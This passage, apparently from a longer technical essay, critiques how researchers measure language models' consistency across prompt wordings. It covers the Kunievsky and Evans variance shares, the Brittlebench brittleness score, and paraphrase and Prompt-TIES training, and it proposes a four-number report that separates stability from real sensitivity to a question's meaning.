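A constant model should get an IS of zero, because it fails the second condition. But its AS is also zero, which is the best possible value, so a tester who publishes only AS would report perfect stability. It would be clearer to report that the answers didn't vary at all.

The nearly constant model is a worse problem because it gets a perfect score. Its answer changes by one day when the disease changes, though the correct answers are about 12 days apart. The shares show where the variation comes from, not how much there is, so a tiny reaction to the subject counts as much as a large one if nothing else varies. Publishing the total variance alongside the shares would reveal the problem, and Kunievsky and Evans plot it for their models.

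The mixed-up model swaps the answers for influenza and chickenpox, and it scores exactly as well as the informed one. Kunievsky and Evans chose to measure consistency rather than correctness. In their example, a model trained on economic data from 2020 is asked about 2023. If it gives the same outdated answer to every wording, they take this as a sign that it understood the question. That is reasonable for outdated knowledge, but it means a high ICI does not show that a model's answers are right.

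Most probes ask for words, which have no variance. For these, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is:

H(v) = I(I; v) + I(p; v | I) + H(v | p, I)

The three terms correspond to IS, AS and MU. The first is the mutual information between intent and answer, or how much knowing the intent reduces the uncertainty about the answer. If a model names a different symptom for each of four diseases, whichever synonyms the tester uses for the diseases, the entropy of its answers is 2 bits and all of it comes from the intent. If the model always answers "pain", the entropy is zero.

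### Results for five models

Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write 24 questions on each of five topics: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had a slot with 12 possible fillings. In a question about how much vitamin C a medium-sized item contains, the fillings included "orange", "kiwi" and "mango". Changing the filling changes the intent, much as changing the disease does in a medical probe.

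The researchers reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. They made 500 versions of each question, used GPT-4.1 to discard any that had changed the meaning, and kept the ten that differed most from each other. Two people then checked 200 rewordings. One judged that 95% of them preserved the intent, and the other judged that 91% did. The researchers collected 1,772,492 responses from three Llama models and two Gemma models.

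In the two smaller Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, about 20% of the variation came from intent. In Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the share was around 50%. The smaller Llama models also had a lower AS, so a tester who looked only at the effect of wording would have ranked them as the most robust, even though most of their variation was random. When the 3-billion-parameter model was asked how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times of the day and week, time explained 3% of the variance in its answers (IS) and wording explained 4% (AS), leaving 93% unexplained by either.

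Larger models' answers can still vary greatly with wording. Gemma 27B had an AS of 69% on a question about how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours and others of more than 100.

The two smaller models had higher MVS, but Kunievsky and Evans warn against reading this as better comprehension. MVS leaves out random variation, so a model that hardly responds to either intent or wording can still have a high ratio between the two. ICI corrects for this by also requiring a high IS, and the three larger models had the highest ICI. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 70-billion-parameter Llama differed little.

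AS is a share of the total variation in a model's answers, and the smaller models' answers varied more overall, so a low AS does not prove that wording had only a small effect. The estimate of AS is also uncertain. Its average across the models was about 16% in one of the paper's robustness checks and 27% in another, although both used the same type of statistical model.

IS also depends on the questions. One question was about the average body mass index of groups such as adults, college students and middle-aged adults, whose true values are close together, so even a well-informed model would have a fairly low IS on it. Comparing models by IS is still fair if they get the same questions, but an IS of 50% doesn't mean that a model understood half of what users wanted.

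A smaller test used the entropy version. The models approved or rejected loans and rated applicants' risk, with 12 applicant profiles and ten wordings for each task. The Gemma models' answers depended mainly on the applicant. Llama 3.3 70B's answers also depended strongly on the applicant, but some wordings changed its decisions about the same person. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

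### The same confound in a newer measure

Romanou and colleagues turn the split of variance in Brittlebench, described earlier, into a brittleness score. If V_b is the total variance of right and wrong answers on benchmark b, and P_b is the part due to edits, the score is

Π = Σ P_b / Σ V_b

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that always picks option A is right on a quarter of the questions. None of the edits in Brittlebench reorders the options, so the model gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. V is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, and both P and the brittleness score are zero. The calculation treats questions whose right answer is A as easy and the others as difficult. The same confound affected synonym variance in 2021.

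The table compares this model with two others on a 100-question test.

| Model | Accuracy | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks option A | 25% | 0 |
| Makes a new random guess after every edit | 25% | 1 |
| Always right on 98 questions, right half the time on the other two | 99% | 0.51 |

The first two models encode equally little knowledge but have the lowest and highest possible scores. The third is almost perfect but appears fairly brittle because so little of its variance comes from item difficulty.

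On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Romanou and colleagues found that edits accounted for more than half of the variance. They suggest that many models are now about equally competent on these tests, so the remaining difference between them is their robustness to surface form. But models that guess on hard questions would also produce a high share, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the score alone.

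The models in the study were not constant. Even the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 43.5% on the unedited tests, and three expert annotators and a judging model rated nearly all of the riskiest edits as preserving the information a reader needed to answer. The study is therefore good evidence about the first of Kunievsky and Evans's conditions, but it contains no edits that test the second.

### When low variance becomes a training goal

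A misleading measure can do more damage in training than in testing, because training changes the model to improve its score. If developers reward a model only for giving the same answer to every wording of a question, it could get a perfect score by giving one answer to all questions. In practice, developers also reward right answers, which limits this problem. A model could still become less sensitive to changes that should alter its answer, as happened with the image classifiers described earlier.

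*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) describes itself as the first study of this trade-off in language models. It calls an altered input "fickle" if the alteration changes the model's answer but not the input's meaning, and "obstinate" if it changes the meaning but not the answer. According to the paper's summary of earlier research on images, adding altered examples to the training data helped against obstinate inputs but was not enough to protect against both kinds.

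Choi's paraphrase training had mixed results in mathematics but improved both accuracy and consistency on general knowledge. The table shows the consistency score, XParaCon, converted back to the average standard deviation per question.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Average standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 points |
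| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 points |

The rise in accuracy suggests that the trained models were still responding to the questions, since a model that had stopped should have become less accurate. But the training may not explain the whole rise. Choi tested the trained models with a prompt that told them to write a paraphrase before answering, and the original models with a prompt that asked for the answer first. Testing the original models with the paraphrase prompt would have shown how much of the rise came from the prompt alone.

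Choi reports no test in which a question's meaning changed. Shuffling the options, as Choi did, exposes a model that always picks the first one, but not a model that ignores the question and picks whichever option looks most plausible. Such a model would choose the same option under every wording, so its standard deviation would be zero.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others, with several human-written templates for each data set. For each template, Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient, which specifies how to adjust each parameter during training to make the right answer more probable. In the smallest Llama model, at least two gradients specified opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by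 about a fifth.

Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's methods, first discards the smallest 20% of each template's adjustments. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total size and averages only those. If the adjustments from four templates are +3, +2, +1 and −2, ordinary averaging gives +1 and Prompt-TIES gives +2.

Sadrieh measured the effect as the variance of the model's score across templates for each test item. Sadrieh points out that items a model always gets wrong make it look more stable than it is, so the main measure includes only "solvable" items, which the model gets right under at least one template.

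This corrects one fault, but a model that always gives the same answer still gets a perfect result. If it answers "pain" for 100 diseases and is right about 30, those 30 count as solvable and have zero variance, so leaving out the other 70 doesn't change the result.

The correction can also improve a model's score when the model gets worse. Suppose a test has two items and six templates. The model gets one item right under every template and the other under only one, so the variances are 0 and 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.14, and the average is 0.07. If training makes the model get the second item wrong under every template, that item no longer counts as solvable, so it drops out of the calculation and the average falls to zero. A tester can avoid this by using the same items before and after training, and by reporting how many changed to always right and how many to always wrong.

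Prompt-TIES and a similar method roughly halved the measure on the two small models. Accuracy fell somewhat on the small Llama model, but on the small Qwen model these methods were also the most accurate. They had no such advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, for which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. Sadrieh also examined six items on which an ordinarily trained model was especially unstable. For four of them, the Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under every template, and at least one of those answers was wrong. Because Sadrieh chose items on which the first model was unstable, almost any other model would probably have looked steadier on them.

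The thesis compares these methods with two existing ones. PPCL penalizes a model for giving different output distributions to different templates, which corresponds to the first of Kunievsky and Evans's conditions. CoIN comes closer to including both conditions, because it trains the model to form similar internal representations of the same item in different templates and different representations of different items in the same template.

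CoIN separated the items after the answer, the point in the text where the training applied. When Sadrieh moved that point to the end of the prompt, the separation there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 on both small models. However, accuracy barely changed on one model and fell by 4.4 points on the other, and the answers were no steadier. A model can therefore represent two questions differently without answering them better, so a tester should check the answers directly.

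Sadrieh did not test whether the trained models' answers changed correctly when a question's meaning changed. Accuracy on the unseen tasks gives some indirect evidence. One could test this directly by swapping the subjects of questions and counting how many answers change correctly, both before and after training. If the answers become steadier across wordings but change correctly less often, the training has made the model less sensitive to meaning.

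### A report with four numbers

A tester can cover both conditions without the 350,000 or so responses per model that Kunievsky and Evans collected. Suppose a test has 600 diseases with three names each and one template, "[X] has symptoms such as [Y]". Pain is a right answer for 24% of the diseases, more than any other symptom, and is also what each model answers when the disease is masked. Here are four numbers the tester could publish, with made-up results for three models:

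| | Strong model | Middling model | Always "pain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (majority-answer baseline: 24%) | 90% | 46% | 24% |
| Item-level agreement across the three names | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Same answer as with the disease masked | 22% | 38% | 100% |
| Correct change when another disease replaces the first | 89% | 40% | 0% |

Comparing a model's accuracy with the baseline shows whether it does better than always giving the most common answer. Testing every disease under every name takes 1,800 prompts, with no extra prompts needed for the baseline. With 600 diseases, an accuracy of 46% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the middling model is clearly above the baseline. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model recognizes synonyms, or how many of its right answers came from the template.

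Item-level agreement replaces synonym variance because gains on some items can't cancel out losses on others. It requires no new prompts, since the tester already has the answers under all three names.

The third number is an item-level alternative to prompt bias. Like prompt bias, it has to be compared with how often the answer is right. Pain is the right answer for 24% of diseases, but the middling model gives it for 38%, so it must wrongly answer pain for at least 14%. The model gets 54% of answers wrong overall, so pain, the template's default answer, accounts for at least a quarter of its errors. With the disease masked, the prompt is the same for every item, so the tester needs only about five prompts, each with a different stand-in for the name.

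For the fourth number, the tester starts with a disease that the model got right and replaces it with one that shares none of its right answers. The change is correct if the new answer is right for the new disease, so the always-"pain" model scores zero. The tester should also report how often the answer changed to a wrong one, which suggests a lack of knowledge, and how often it stayed the same, which suggests insensitivity. For the middling model, these might be 47% and 13%.

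In a fixed template, this swap requires no new prompts. Replacing influenza with glaucoma produces a prompt the model has already answered, so the tester only has to pair up existing results. Picking one of the three names at random for each disease also makes the test harder for a model that recognizes only textbook names. The pairs are not independent, because each disease appears in many of them, so the tester should estimate the error by resampling diseases instead of pairs.

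Checking the lists of right answers takes the most work. If a list omits a real symptom, two diseases that share it may seem to have no right answers in common, and the tester will count a correct answer as a failure to change. Longer questions also take more work. In an exam question about a patient, the other details have to fit the new disease, so a physician would have to write a new version and its answer.

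Swapping diseases doesn't test whether the model uses the rest of the sentence. To check this, the tester could keep the disease, change the template to "The treatment for [X] is [Y]", and count how often the model still names a symptom. With all three names, that would take another 1,800 prompts.
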